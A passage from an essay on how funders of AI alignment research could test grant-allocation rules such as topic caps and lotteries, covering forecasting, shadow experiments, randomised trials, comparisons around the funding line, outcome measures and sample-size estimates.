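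To test a cap, the funder would record each topic's applications, good proposals and awards over the past few years, using the topic labels it will use later. Staff would then write down predictions, such as "A's share of awards will fall from 67% to 30%, and good proposals on other topics will rise by a fifth". They should also predict individual projects' outcomes. If they give a project an 80% chance of producing a usable tool and it does, their squared error is 0.04, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over many projects, the scores could show whether staff are too optimistic about their favourite topic.

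Alignment funders have some experience with such forecasts. *A Partial History of Partial Randomisation* (Stafford, 2024) lists a 2024 talk in RoRI's series for funders about a pilot of forecasting in science funding. One of the talk's two speakers worked at Open Philanthropy.

*The experimental research funder's handbook* (Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues) recommends a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine that the trial has failed and list possible reasons. For a cap, the list would probably include relabelling and a shortage of good proposals on other topics. Staff can then collect the data that would reveal each problem. If the topic mix doesn't change, they will know whether the idea was wrong or nobody really applied the cap.

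### Trying a rule on paper

The cheapest test is a shadow experiment, in which the funder makes its decisions as usual and works out what the new rule would have done. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* that this method suits lotteries especially well. If a panel chose 10 proposals from 100 fundable ones, the funder can calculate the probability that a lottery would have produced any given mix of topics. It can apply a cap to past decisions just as easily.

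RoRI ran a shadow experiment at its field's 2025 conference to test whether a language model could match proposals to reviewers. It collected 1,323 reviews of 441 submissions and asked reviewers how well suited they were to the submissions they reviewed. It analysed the data only after the organisers had settled the programme, so the test couldn't affect anyone's chances. The model's match scores predicted how suitable reviewers felt, but Stafford says only "maybe" on whether the model would improve matching.

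RoRI is recruiting funding schemes, with UKRI leading, for a shadow experiment on whether staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. An alignment funder could run the same test to see whether its staff could safely screen entries to a lottery.

A shadow experiment can't show how applicants would respond to a rule, because the rule never affects them. The US Air Force's programme for small companies suggests that the response can be large. According to Bendiscioli and colleagues, when the programme added a stream in which applicants proposed their own topics, that stream attracted very different applicants from the set-topic stream, and the results of the funded projects also changed. A simulation based on the old applicants would not have shown these changes.

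### Randomising part of the rule

A funder that replaces topics in stages can draw lots for which ones open first and use the topics that have to wait as a comparison. The invented funder could pick three of its six topics at random and count the good proposals on each a year later. But there are only 20 ways to choose three topics from six, so even if opening a topic had no effect, all three open topics would do better than all three closed ones 5% of the time. A test with so few topics can suggest that a rotation works but can hardly be conclusive.

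Randomising proposals gives more information. Bendiscioli and colleagues suggest running two selection methods side by side, funding the proposals that both would choose, and drawing lots among those that only one would choose. In the invented programme, nine proposals on A and ten on other topics would be funded with or without a 30% cap. Another 11 on A would be funded only without the cap, and another 11 on other topics only with it. The funder could fund the first 19 and choose the other 11 grants by lot from the remaining 22.

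This shows whether the last grants on A are worth more than the next grants on other topics, which is what matters for a cap. It also avoids funding anything that both methods would reject. The funder could test a higher quality bar in the same way, by drawing lots among the proposals on A that fall between the old bar and the new one.

### Around the funding line and after rejection

If a funder won't randomise, it can compare proposals just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a later difference between them is probably due to the money. Under a cap there are two lines, one for A and one for everything else. The cap is too tight if funding makes a bigger difference at A's line than at the other, and is moving money in the right direction if the reverse is true.

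This comparison fails if staff know where the line is and raise a favourite's score to get it over. It needs even more proposals than a randomised trial does. It covers only projects near the line, so the funder can't use it to predict what would happen if it closed the topic.

Either comparison requires the funder to follow applicants it rejected. It can ask for their consent in the application form, then send a short survey after one and two years asking whether the project went ahead, who paid for it and whether the team changed topic. If most of the rejected projects on A went ahead with other funders' money, the cap changed who paid for the research more than it changed which research got done. In the grantmaking.ai round, applicants agree to report other funding they receive while the round is open, and grantees must post public updates every quarter. Asking rejected applicants for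 one update a year would make those records much more useful. Rejected applicants are less likely to reply, as in the New Zealand survey, so the funder should also check public records.

### Outcomes other than citations

Citations arrive late and favour crowded topics. RoRI has been developing a standard set of outcomes for trials of lotteries. The list in Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, includes the number of applications, how innovative the projects are, the time that applicants and reviewers spend, and what people think of those who win. An alignment funder could add some of its own:

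- the mix of topics among applications, good proposals and awards
- whether anyone outside the team has used its tool, dataset or result
- whether grantees publish negative results
- whether grantees still work on the topic, or in alignment at all, two years after the grant ends

Success in review is a poor substitute for these outcomes. Bendiscioli and colleagues describe an experiment in which a grant programme for social entrepreneurs randomly varied one paragraph of an email to applicants. Applicants whose email stressed money or practical support wrote proposals that did better in review than those whose email stressed helping communities, but their enterprises were less likely to succeed once funded. A funder that measured only review results would therefore have chosen the wrong email.

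The amount of data a funder has also depends on which outcome it measures. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a call with 100 applications, each with three investigators and four reviews, and a 10% success rate. Such a call yields 400 reviews and 300 applicants to study, but only ten awards. One round may therefore be enough to find out what applicants think of a rule, but measuring the rule's effect on research could take many rounds.

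### What one funder can learn

To show how long such a trial could take, Stafford and colleagues imagined testing a lottery at a large British funder of health research. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations in patient benefit. The number of funded projects needed in each group is roughly

n = 21/d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations. That gives about 132 projects per group, or 264 in all. With a 20% success rate, the trial needs 1,320 applications. If the funder had 180 suitable applications a year, awarding the grants would take 7.3 years, and the results for patients would arrive in about year 17.

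Alignment funders could measure results sooner than that, but most make few grants. At the 2025 rates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Schmidt Sciences would need almost ten years to make 264 grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would need three. Coefficient Giving would need little more than a year if every grant could enter the trial, but many of its grants are renewals or go to organisations its staff helped to design.

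The invented funder's test of disputed proposals would cover 66 grants in six years, about 33 in each group. That is a quarter of the sample needed to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so the test could reliably detect only a very large difference in research quality, about 0.8 standard deviations. If it found no difference, the funder shouldn't conclude that the cap was harmless.

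Funders could pool their results if they agreed on topics, outcomes and a version of the rule. Merle Jacob, a research policy professor who reviewed the Stafford and colleagues paper, doubted this would often be practical because funders have different legal powers. She suggested testing a rule across several schemes at one funder instead. In alignment, Coefficient Giving is probably the only funder large enough to do that. Smaller funders can still measure their topic mix, the time people spend and what happens to rejected applicants, and publish the figures in a form others can add to.
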